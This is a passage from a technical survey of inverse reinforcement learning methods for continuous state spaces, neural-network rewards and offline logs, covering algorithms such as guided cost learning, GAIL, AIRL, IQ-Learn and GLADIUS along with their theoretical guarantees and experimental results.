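Most problems aren't linear-quadratic, but the idea of balancing costs still applies. If a trajectory is optimal and no constraint is in the way, a small change to any action has no first-order effect on the total cost. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of features with weights θ_i, and let g_i be the vector of derivatives of feature i's total with respect to all the actions. The observer needs the dynamics to compute g_i, because each action affects all later states. The observer then minimises the violation, or residual,

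‖Σ_i θ_i g_i‖²,

with the weights constrained to add up to 1 so that they cannot all be zero. This is a least-squares problem and requires no planning.

In the one-dimensional example, the agent starts at 1 and visits 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Its first move is −0.5, and the later positions sum to 1. The derivative of the total cost with respect to the first move is 2r(−0.5) + 2q(1), which is zero when q/r = 0.5.

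The method can give the wrong answer if the record is incomplete. If the observer sees only three moves and treats them as the whole plan, the least-squares answer is 0.60. Jin and colleagues had a similar problem when they treated a series of replanned actions as one long plan, which roughly doubled the prediction errors, to 0.33 and 0.79. Their conditions treat the unseen remainder of each plan as unknown, which makes the equations harder to solve because they multiply unknown costs by unknown actions. When they added 5% noise to the actions, the advantage shrank at four steps and disappeared at two.

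A small residual is also weak evidence that a cost explains the behaviour. If the agent's actions don't affect a feature, such as the weather, its derivatives are zero, so putting all the weight on it gives a residual of zero. Costs that barely respond to actions also give small residuals. The condition holds at maxima as well as minima.

### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, correct for this by asking how sharply the reward peaks at the demonstration. They assume deterministic dynamics and a maximum-entropy demonstrator, so the probability of an action sequence is the exponential of its total reward, divided by an integral over all possible sequences. They approximate the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one. If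 g is the vector of first derivatives of the total reward with respect to the d action variables, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the log-likelihood is approximately

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises rewards under which a small change would improve the demonstration. The second favours rewards under which small changes would make the demonstration much worse.

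Suppose a person aims for a known point c, and the reward is −(w/2)(u − c)². Minimising the reward's squared derivative alone would give w = 0, which means the person doesn't care where they land. If the person typically misses by 0.1, the full formula gives w = 100, so greater precision implies a stronger preference.

This method requires demonstrations to be only locally optimal. A skilled driver may take every bend perfectly on an unnecessarily long route. Assuming global optimality would imply that something is wrong with the shorter route, whereas Levine and Koltun's method compares the drive only with small variations of it. In their navigation tests, it learned the right policy from locally optimal examples, while standard maximum entropy did not, however many examples it had. But if the driver did have a reason to avoid the shorter route, the method ignores that evidence.

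Levine and Koltun's method also scales well. Computing the likelihood directly takes time proportional to the cube of the path's length, but linearising the dynamics reduces this to time proportional to the length. Their project page corrects an indexing error in an equation needed for the faster version. On a simulated arm, the grid required by standard maximum entropy IRL became unmanageable beyond two joints, while their method handled more.

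They also tested it on human driving in a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. They learned rewards for three driving styles from sixteen 13-second examples and compared the resulting drives with held-out human drives. "Close" in the table means within two car lengths.

| Style | Speed in km/h, learned / human | Seconds close behind other cars, learned / human | Seconds close in front, learned / human |
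|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgater | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun call the learned and human figures similar, which seems fair for the aggressive driver. But the learned tailgater drives 15% more slowly than the human one and never gets in front of anyone. Since nobody knows the human drivers' true rewards, the comparison tests only how well the learned drivers imitate them.

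The method needs derivatives, so it fails if the features have jumps, such as a fixed penalty for crossing a line. It also doesn't cover random dynamics. The formula is undefined if the demonstration sits in a valley of the proposed reward, so the algorithm starts with an artificial peak and gradually removes it.

### Problems that become linear

Dvijotham and Todorov avoid planning by changing the problem. Their agent directly chooses the probabilities π(x′ | x) of the next state. If it does nothing, the system follows its passive dynamics p(x′ | x), such as a pendulum swinging under gravity. The agent pays a state cost q(x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ π log(π/p), which measures how far it pushes the system from its natural course. If v is the lowest expected future cost and z = exp(−v), then in tasks that end on reaching a goal,

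z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ_x′ p(x′ | x) z(x′),

and the best π(x′ | x) is proportional to p(x′ | x) z(x′). The Bellman equation has become linear in z.

For the inverse problem, the observer finds the v that makes the recorded transitions most probable, by minimising

Σ_n [v(x′_n) + log Σ_x′ p(x′ | x_n) exp(−v(x′))].

This function is convex. The cost is then q(x) = v(x) + log Σ_x′ p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)), and the observer never has to plan.

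In the two-room example, we treat random pressing as the passive dynamics and replace v with 0.9v inside the exponentials to account for discounting. The observed log-odds of 0.9 then give the correct cost difference of 1 between the rooms. The room costs are unique up to a constant because the model fixes the cost of actions in advance and does not allow a preference for particular buttons.

On a pendulum task, the recovered policy had an average cost of 13.06, which was nearly optimal, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 57.21 for another earlier method. But the task fitted the new method's assumptions exactly, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was limited to ten action values to save time. A fairer test used ordinary grid worlds, which fit the assumptions only approximately. There the recovered policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% above it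 on the largest.

For continuous states, the sum over x′ becomes an integral again. Dvijotham and Todorov approximate it on a small local grid. This wouldn't work in high dimensions, though they suggest standard approximations for Gaussian integrals. The observer also needs features that describe v, which are harder to design than features of the cost. Levine and Koltun found that, for this reason, the method generalised poorly in their navigation tests. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* adds that a value function may not suit new dynamics. The formula for q avoids this problem only where the estimate of v is accurate.

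The model also ties control cost to noise. In its continuous form, control and noise must act on the same variables, and as *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) explains, an input with more noise must have a lower control cost. This would mean that a person with one shaky hand finds that hand less tiring to use, which there is no reason to expect. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) identifies a deeper problem. The model assumes that an agent can choose any distribution over next states, which may require the agent to react to noise before it occurs. Similarly, agents in the 2008 maximum-entropy model can partly choose the outcomes of random transitions. The 2022 paper's reformulation removes this assumption and keeps the inverse problem convex.

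### What has been proved for continuous spaces

None of these methods guarantees a correct reward from a finite sample in a general continuous problem. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, gave such a guarantee for problems with one state variable between −1 and 1 and a finite set of actions. It assumes that the observer knows the optimal policy exactly and estimates the dynamics by sampling transitions. A recovered reward counts as correct if the policy is strictly optimal under it, even if it is not the true reward.

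They write the transition densities and the reward as sums of orthonormal functions, like the sines and cosines of a Fourier series, and keep the first k. The policy's action must beat every alternative in every state, which is an infinite list of inequalities. They check points a distance c apart and assume that the advantage changes at a rate of at most ρ in between. A linear programme then finds the reward with the smallest coefficients that passes. If some reward of unit size gives an advantage of at least β everywhere, and the omitted terms are small enough, the number of samples needed for a success probability of 1 − δ is of the order of

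k² log(k/δ)/(β − cρ)².

The guarantee also requires the absolute values of the coefficients in each row of the dynamics matrix to sum to less than 1/(2γ), where γ is the discount factor. In any orthonormal basis that includes a constant function, the sum for one row is always at least 1 because probabilities add up to 1, so the guarantee covers only discount factors below one half. Dexter and colleagues ran their main experiment with a discount factor of 0.7, and the failure rate still fell with more samples as predicted, so the algorithm may work in more cases than the theorem covers.

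The number of test points and samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dexter and colleagues avoid this growth when the state splits into small groups of variables that evolve independently given the action, because the observer can then solve each group separately and add up the rewards. The joints of an arm don't split this way, since moving one affects the others.

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, allow continuous actions too. They assume that states and actions are bounded and that costs and dynamics change smoothly, without sudden jumps. A cost c(x, a) fits an expert if there is a function v for which

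c(x, a) + γE[v(x′)] − v(x) ≥ 0

everywhere, with equality wherever the expert goes. Allowing violations of up to ε makes the expert optimal to within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99 that is 101ε, so ε has to be small.

To make the problem finite, the method writes c and v as weighted sums of known functions and imposes the inequality only at randomly chosen state-action pairs. The number of pairs needed grows roughly as (1/ε)^D, where D counts the state and action variables together. For the seven-joint arm, D is 21, so halving ε multiplies the number by about two million. The number of expert trajectories grows only as 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a factor that depends on the number of cost functions in the sum. The exponential growth is therefore mainly in computation and simulation rather than in expert data. A one-dimensional test needed far fewer samples than the theory required.

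To exclude constant costs, they also require the left side of the inequality to integrate to 1 over all states and actions, but this doesn't exclude the look-alike. If the expert follows a = −kx, setting v = 0 and the cost to a suitably scaled (a + kx)² satisfies every condition. The functions in their test can express that cost exactly.

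## Continuous control with neural networks and sampling

The methods described so far require known dynamics, and most also require a list of features. When a robot pours almonds from one cup into another, it is hard to write equations for the sliding nuts or to say in advance which measurements of the scene matter. Since about 2016, researchers have dealt with this by using a neural network as the reward function and replacing planning with trials on the robot or in a simulator.

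### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory τ has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z. The cost c is a neural network that takes in the robot's state, and Z is the integral of exp(−c(τ)) over all trajectories. As in the discrete case, each update compares the demonstrations with the behaviour that the model predicts. An observer without the dynamics cannot compute that prediction, but can estimate it from samples. If the trajectories τ_j come from a known distribution q, each one gets the weight

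w_j = exp(−c(τ_j))/q(τ_j),

and the weighted samples stand in for the model's prediction. The update lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples in proportion to their weights.

The estimate is poor unless q often produces trajectories with a low cost. If two equally likely samples have costs of 2 and 7, the cheaper one counts 148 times as much, so a thousand clumsy attempts may be worth only a handful of good ones. Earlier sampling methods chose q in advance. Guided cost learning uses the robot's own controller as q and improves it along the way:

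1. Run the current controller a few times and store the trajectories.
2. Update the cost network, using batches of demonstrations and stored trajectories.
3. Fit a linear model of the dynamics around the latest trajectories, and use it to improve the controller slightly under the new cost.
4. Return to step 1.

Earlier algorithms solved a full planning problem for every candidate reward. This method only partially updates the policy for each cost function, and it limits how far the new policy's trajectories may differ from the old policy's. This saves time and stops the policy from exploiting errors in a partly trained cost function.

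The samples used to estimate Z must also include the demonstrations. Otherwise the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrated trajectories, because there are no samples nearby to raise the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues found that this often happened. They also added two penalties, since a network with thousands of parameters can fit 30 demonstrations in many ways. One discourages abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory, and the other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration. A steadily falling cost is easier to optimise, but it is also partly a measure of progress, so it may reward the way the demonstrator reached the goal as well as the goal itself.

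"Guided Cost Learning" tested its method on a PR2 robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the robot's arm. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack, where a hand-written cost had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The method succeeded every time, while an earlier sampling method never did. New controllers trained on the final learned cost for other rack positions also succeeded every time.

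Pouring almonds was harder. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept learning the cost while training on each new cup position, but only 34% of the time when it trained a controller on the finished cost. The cost was good enough to guide training but not to define the task by itself. For such tasks, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

### Imitation without a lasting reward

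*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), or GAIL, aims only for the policy. It trains a discriminator D(s, a), a network that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. The two networks pursue opposite goals in a saddle-point problem:

min over π, max over D of E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

The discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner is trained to make them indistinguishable while keeping some randomness in its policy. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is η_E/(η_E + η_π), where η_E and η_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. With this discriminator, the first two terms of the objective measure how different the occupancy measures are. GAIL therefore matches how often the expert visits every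 state-action pair, whereas Abbeel and Ng matched a short list of features.

During training, the learner uses the discriminator's output as a reward, for example log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(η_E/η_π) for the best discriminator. Suppose the expert in the two rooms starts in A and heads for B with probability 0.711, while the learner presses at random. The reward is then 0.70 for staying in B, −0.20 for leaving B, −0.97 for staying in A and −0.07 for switching to B. Switching to B has a negative reward even though the expert usually switches, because the learner spends more time in A than the expert does. The learner can use these rewards to correct its behaviour, but they don't measure what the expert values. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so the reward is zero for every press and a new agent could learn nothing from it.

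In practice, training rarely reaches that point. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping, trained new agents on frozen rewards. Agents trained with GAIL's discriminator as the reward reached held-out destinations in 61.7% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for a random policy. A frozen discriminator can therefore be useful, perhaps because it still separates good behaviour from bad. But the result varied by 10.6 percentage points between runs, and nothing in GAIL's objective favours a discriminator that stays useful. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, accordingly class GAIL as imitation and guided cost learning as IRL.

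### Separating the reward from its shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it would contain a reward. In adversarial IRL, or AIRL, it has the form

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of the action, which the algorithm already knows. When the learner matches the expert and D is one half, exp(f) must equal the expert's action probability. The function f is therefore log π(a | s) instead of a constant. Unfortunately, this is the look-alike reward, which only copies behaviour.

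To get past it, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward, and the terms in h absorb potential shaping. Each iteration collects trajectories with the current policy, trains g and h to distinguish them from the expert's, and improves the policy with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This training reward equals f − log π(a | s), so the policy maximises f plus entropy. After training, the observer keeps g and discards h.

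Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the soft value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy policy, with a known temperature and discount factor.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- One-step links connect all the states, as in the earlier condition for recovering a state-only reward.
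- Training finds the ideal f for every possible transition.

The proof is short. With temperature 1 and deterministic dynamics, log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and the ideal f equals this on every possible transition. If e(s) stands for h(s) − V(s), it follows that

g(s) − r(s) = e(s) − γe(s′).

The left side does not depend on s′, so e must be the same in every state that can follow s. The links extend this equality to all states, so e and g − r are both constant. In the two rooms, f is −0.341 for a transition into B and −1.241 for a transition into A. A state-based g can fit these values only if it is 1 higher in B than in A, which matches the difference in r.

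The argument fails when transitions are random. If a button can lead to either room, the ideal f is still log π(a | s) for both outcomes, so h would have to be equal in the two rooms even if their true values differ. Fu and colleagues treat f as a rough, single-sample estimate in this case and give no guarantee. The last condition is also hard to meet, because in practice the discriminator is trained on few of the possible transitions.

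Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that several later studies found poor transfer, and that some blamed the linking condition for being too idealised. They propose a weaker condition, that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and n is the number of states. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this. But the condition is too weak to guarantee recovery of the reward. It holds in the earlier day-and-night example with one state for each, where behaviour cannot reveal whether the agent prefers day or night.

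Their practical advice does not depend on this theorem. They attribute poor transfer to unstable training and recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy. Training on the finished reward can then use an algorithm that reuses old data and so needs fewer trials.

### The ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by changing the environment after learning the reward. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and they then moved the gap in the wall to the other side. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Each score is an average of five runs, and higher is better.

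| Method | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Discriminator on whole trajectories, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, unlike the original expert, which ran sideways. None of the other learned methods got it to move forwards. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about the goal, though the ant scored only 41% of what it achieved with the true reward. The network for g was a linear function of the state, so the reward's simplicity may partly explain the success. In the Arctic study, a state-only g again transferred best, with new agents reaching 80.9%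 of the held-out destinations.

The methods rank differently on the undamaged ant, where GAIL scored 1,359, AIRL with actions 1,239 and AIRL with states only 1,089, compared with 1,538 for the expert. The state-only version, whose reward transferred best, was thus the weakest imitator of the three. On another simulated animal, the half-cheetah, it scored 892 and the version with actions 1,840. Behavioural cloning learns no reward, yet it averages 0.93 of the expert's score over five such tasks in the *Benchmark Summary* of imitation, a library of imitation algorithms. A high imitation score is therefore no evidence that a method has recovered a reward.

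### When rewards depend on actions

Fu and colleagues use a three-state example, similar to the two-room look-alike, to show why the version with actions fails. The true reward depends on whether the agent returns from a good state or a bad one, but the recovered reward is assigned to the actions that lead to those states. If those actions swap effects, an agent maximizing the recovered reward goes to the bad state every time.

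*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also states a theorem that only state-only rewards can transfer to all dynamics when the true reward depends only on the state. This is too strong, because potential-based shaping defined on transitions, unlike shaping defined on actions, leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

Restricting g to states prevents the reward from penalising a robot's motor effort or reflecting a person's dislike of certain movements. A state-only reward may also fit the behaviour perfectly when it is wrong, so AIRL would return a preference for room B even if the agent cared only about the buttons.

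### Cheaper inner loops

All of these methods alternate between updating a reward and improving a policy, and improving the policy takes most of the time. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes only a small policy-improvement step before each gradient step on the reward, and shows that this can still converge. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) also avoids a discriminator, and limits how much the reward may change at once to keep training stable.

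*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) searches over soft Q-functions instead of rewards. Each Q determines a policy, through the softmax, and a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V is the log-sum-exp of Q.

The saddle-point problem then becomes a single maximisation over Q. With continuous actions, V is an integral, so practical versions usually still train a policy to sample actions.

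As with maximum causal entropy, the objective amounts to the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions. If Q is unrestricted, this value is the same for the true reward and the look-alike. The reward that IQ-Learn recovers therefore depends on its reward penalty and the form of the network, although the policy can be excellent with either reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces exploration by starting the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations. Suppose a task consists of 20 left-or-right choices, and only one sequence succeeds. A learner that always starts at the beginning needs about a million random attempts to find it. If the learner can start where the expert made the final choice, it needs only a couple of attempts to learn that choice. It can then work backwards through the earlier choices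 and learn the whole sequence in about 40 attempts.

Resetting the learner to the expert's states requires a simulator that can start in any recorded state, and a physical robot is hard to place in an arbitrary state. A learner that starts only from the expert's states also gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so Swamy and colleagues include a version that starts some episodes from the ordinary initial states. The resets make it easier to find a good policy for each reward, but they don't reduce the ambiguity in the reward.

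### Removing the loop

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the alternation altogether. They begin by training a diffusion policy, a network that generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To do this, the network must learn in which direction to move a noisy action to make it more like the expert's. That direction is the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the action. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert,

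∇_a log π(a | s) = ∇_a Q(s, a)/α,

because V(s) does not depend on the action. If the expert's actions in some state are normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the gradient is −100(a − 0.3). With temperature 1, Q must then be −50(a − 0.3)² plus an unknown number for that state.

The method then proceeds in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. **Values.** Train a Q-network to match these gradients, and require expert actions to score higher than slightly altered ones by a set margin. Then find the V(s) for which exp((Q − V)/α) averages 1 over the actions of a reference policy, which is usually uniform. This gives the log-sum-exp without an explicit integral.
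2. **Offsets.** Estimate the unknown number b(s) for each state and add it to Q. Then fit V again.
3. **Reward.** Compute Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for each recorded transition and train a reward network to predict it.

The second stage must choose the offsets b(s), but the expert's action probabilities are the same for any choice, which is the central ambiguity of IRL. Chen and colleagues choose offsets that make the squared rewards small, and they also penalise the offsets themselves. They set the value of terminal states to zero, which provides real information where an episode ends, but elsewhere they assume that rewards are small. In the two rooms, minimising the squared reward gives the same mixture as the earlier gradient steps from zero, with a weight of about 0.45 on being in B.

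They compared the method with eight others on three mazes (PointMaze), a simulated kitchen with a robot arm (Franka Kitchen), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) and turning a pen with a robot hand (Adroit). The correlations below are between recovered and true rewards on the same state-action pairs, and the hours include time spent training the diffusion policy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Correlation, loop-free | Correlation, best other method | Hours, loop-free | Hours, fastest other method |
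|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, U-shaped | 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| PointMaze, medium | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 2.65 |
| PointMaze, large | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.80 | 3.05 |
| Franka Kitchen | 19 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Push-T | 200 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Adroit pen | 200 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 3.79 |

The loop-free method clearly saves time, although anyone who wants a controller must still train one on the learned reward. Its gains in correlation are mostly small, but no single competing method was best on every task. Averaged over all six tasks, the loop-free method's correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for maximum-likelihood IRL, 0.66 for AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

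New agents trained on the recovered rewards solved the U-shaped maze 98% of the time, but the medium and large mazes only 39% and 31% of the time. In the U-shaped maze, halving the margin used in the first stage cut success to 57%, and doubling it cut success to 61%. An observer who doesn't know the true reward might struggle to find the right margin.

Chen and colleagues tested all the rewards in the original environments, so their results do not show whether the rewards would still work if the dynamics changed. Correlations of this size do not show this either. In the two rooms, the reward with a weight of 0.45 has a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward, the same as in the kitchen, but an agent with this reward would slightly favour A once the buttons swap effects.

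### Rewards reused in new conditions

Some other recent methods aim directly at transfer. *BC-IRL* (Szot and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy on the learned reward and adjusts the reward until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. In difficult new task settings, policies trained on its rewards succeeded more than twice as often as those from earlier IRL methods. BC-IRL must compute how changes in the reward alter the trained policy, so it still trains a policy in an inner loop.

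Newer results on damaged ants and altered mazes look stronger than those of 2017. The Wizwand leaderboard *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)* lists a score of 2,918 for TraIRL, a 2025 method, on an ant with two disabled legs. The expert scores 3,369, and f-IRL, an older method that matches the expert's state distribution, scores 1,598. On Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, TRIRL, a 2026 method, transfers with a normalised score of 96, compared with 6 for AIRL. Fu and colleagues reported almost perfect transfer for AIRL in a similar maze, so AIRL's success may depend heavily on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues' account of unstable training also suggests this.

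More varied data are a stronger basis for transfer than a better network. Gui, Banerjee and Doshi (2026) train one encoder to represent the dynamics and another the goal, so that a reward can carry over to new combinations of the two after a few examples. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the expert for demonstrations under several dynamics. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough reward, then repeatedly picks those that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove bounds on the number of demonstrations needed for a reward that transfers to any dynamics, and the rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. But the expert has to be available to perform under each one, with the same goal throughout.

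Robotics researchers have also begun to derive rewards from models that estimate a task's progress from camera images. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained on two real tasks, handling parcels and storing medicine bottles. The dataset contains 3,156 episodes in which people marked the stages of the task and the robot's mistakes. A robot can earn a reward whenever the estimate rises, even if the robot works quite differently from the demonstrator. But people decided what counted as progress when they labelled the stages, so researchers cannot use the model to infer what a demonstrator was trying to achieve.

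## Working from recorded data alone

The neural-network methods described so far try out each new policy on a robot or in a simulator. Many observers have only a fixed log of states, actions and next states, and inferring rewards from such a log alone is called offline IRL. In one of Kang's examples, a health economist may want to learn from physicians' treatment decisions how they weigh risks against benefits, but cannot try treatments on patients.

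An observer can learn little from a log about actions that the demonstrator avoided. Suppose a doctor gives medicine to 100 similar patients and never chooses surgery, the only alternative. With 95% confidence, the probability of surgery is below 3%. Under the softmax model at temperature 1, surgery's Q-value is therefore at least 3.5 below that of medicine, but it could be 5 below or 500 below. Because no patient in the log had surgery, the observer also can't tell how much of the low value comes from the operation and how much from its consequences. Any figure for the reward of surgery must come from an assumption, such as a formula for the reward or the way a neural network happens to extrapolate.

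The observer could estimate the transition dynamics from the log and run one of the earlier algorithms on the estimate. But Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point out that the amount of data needed for this can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The estimate is also least reliable for actions that are rare in the log, and a planner will tend to choose the rare actions whose results the estimate overrates.

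### Learning values from recorded transitions

Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimator, which Rawat and Rust describe, does without a model of the dynamics. Like Hotz and Miller's method, it starts from the demonstrator's estimated choice probabilities and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s, a). The Q-value is then

Q(s, a) = θ · h(s, a) + g(s, a),

where h is the expected discounted total of each feature and g is the expected discounted entropy of the demonstrator's later choices. Neither depends on θ. The first satisfies

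h(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[h(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the demonstrator's next action. Temporal-difference learning replaces the expectation with what the log shows happened next, which leaves an error of φ(s, a) + γh(s′, a′) − h(s, a) for each record. Adusumilli and Eckardt write h as a weighted sum of known functions, and choose the weights so that the errors, multiplied by each function in turn, average to zero over the log. This requires solving one linear system. They estimate g in a similar way, then find the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely.

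In the two-room example, this method uses a long log to get the same totals of future visits to B as Hotz and Miller's method, but it doesn't require the observer to specify what the buttons do.

Errors in h and g carry over into θ. A third stage therefore adjusts the equation for θ so that small errors in the first stage have no first-order effect on its estimate. If the observer knows the right formula for the transition dynamics, Rust's nested algorithm is still more precise. Its advantage shrinks when that formula has more parameters, and eventually the temporal-difference estimator does better.

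Adusumilli and Eckardt also offer a version for rewards that are not weighted sums. It repeatedly fits a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, to its own latest estimate of future value. Kang and colleagues warn that such repeated fitting can diverge even with unlimited data.

### Joining a likelihood to a Bellman error

Kang and colleagues instead train a network for Q in a single optimisation. With unlimited data, it would minimise

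E[ −log π_Q(a | s) + 1{a = a₀} (r(s, a) + γE[V_Q(s′)] − Q(s, a))² ],

where π_Q is the softmax of Q, V_Q is its log-sum-exp and a₀ is the anchor action. The first term is the likelihood that behavioural cloning uses, and it determines only the differences between Q-values in the same state. The second is the squared Bellman error. It counts only records of the anchor action, since the reward is unknown elsewhere, and it fixes the level of the Q-values in each state. Together they determine Q, and hence the reward, in every state that the demonstrator reaches.

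The squared error should use the average over next states inside the square, but each record in the log gives only one next state. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, its correct Q-value is 4.5. Each record then shows an error of 4.5 or −4.5, so the average squared error is 20.25 even though Q is correct. The network can reduce this false error by giving the two next states more similar values. More data doesn't remove the extra 20.25, because that amount is γ² times the variance of the next state's value.

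A second network, ζ(s, a), removes this bias by learning to predict V_Q(s′). Its average squared error estimates the variance, which the algorithm multiplies by γ² and subtracts. The algorithm, called GLADIUS, works as follows:

1. Draw batches of records from the log.
2. Hold Q fixed and improve ζ's predictions of V_Q(s′).
3. Hold ζ fixed and take a gradient step on Q, using the likelihood and the corrected Bellman error.
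4. Repeat, then compute the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the second network is unnecessary.

Kang and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the global minimum even though the loss is not convex in the network's weights. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true Q, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that changes to the weights can adjust the outputs at all the recorded points independently. With a further condition linking the loss to errors in Q, the typical error falls as N^(−1/2) in the number of records N and, at best, as T^(−1/4) in the number of updates T. At that rate, halving the part of the error due to optimisation would take 16 times as many updates. The guarantee averages errors over the situations in which the demonstrator was observed, so it does not cover states the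 demonstrator never reached.

Sufficiently wide networks meet the requirement for independent adjustment with high probability. But a network needs at least as many weights as there are points to adjust, and the largest experiment in the paper has roughly 80,000 different states and a network with two hidden layers of ten units each. The theorem doesn't cover that experiment, so the evidence there is purely empirical.

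### A test on simulated buses

The experiments use a simulated version of Rust's bus problem with 20 mileage levels. Running a bus for another period costs 1 per mileage level, replacing the engine costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Some tests add irrelevant variables, which the algorithm has to learn to ignore. The table gives the average percentage error in the recovered reward for 1,000 buses observed over 100 periods. SAmQ is an earlier method that groups similar states.

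| Irrelevant variables | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113.0 | 72.2 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.79 | 112.0 | 150.9 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.77 | 192.2 | 171.1 |
| 20 | 6.07 | out of reach | 180.1 | 180.0 |
| 100 | 11.35 | out of reach | 321.1 | 288.8 |

With no irrelevant variables, Rust's algorithm had an error of 0.71%, even though it received the true transition probabilities and the correct formula for the reward. GLADIUS can handle 100 extra variables, but it is only slightly more accurate than SAmQ where both run. The large errors of the last two methods come mostly from the ambiguity in the reward. Their objectives don't enforce the Bellman equation for the anchor action, so nothing in them singles out the true reward from the others that fit the data. Even with 5,000 buses, IQ-Learn's error was 119%.

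Averaging the error over the log also hides what happens where data are scarce. In the counts reported for 1,000 buses, the manager keeps the engine 7,994 times at the lowest mileage, once at level 8 and never at levels 9 and 10. At level 10, the true reward for keeping it is −10. GLADIUS estimates −9.36 and Rust's algorithm −10.12. Rust's estimate is closer because the algorithm assumes that costs rise linearly with mileage, which is correct here. If costs rose sharply at high mileage, both methods could be badly wrong there and the average error would hardly change.

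### Confidence intervals for rewards and policies

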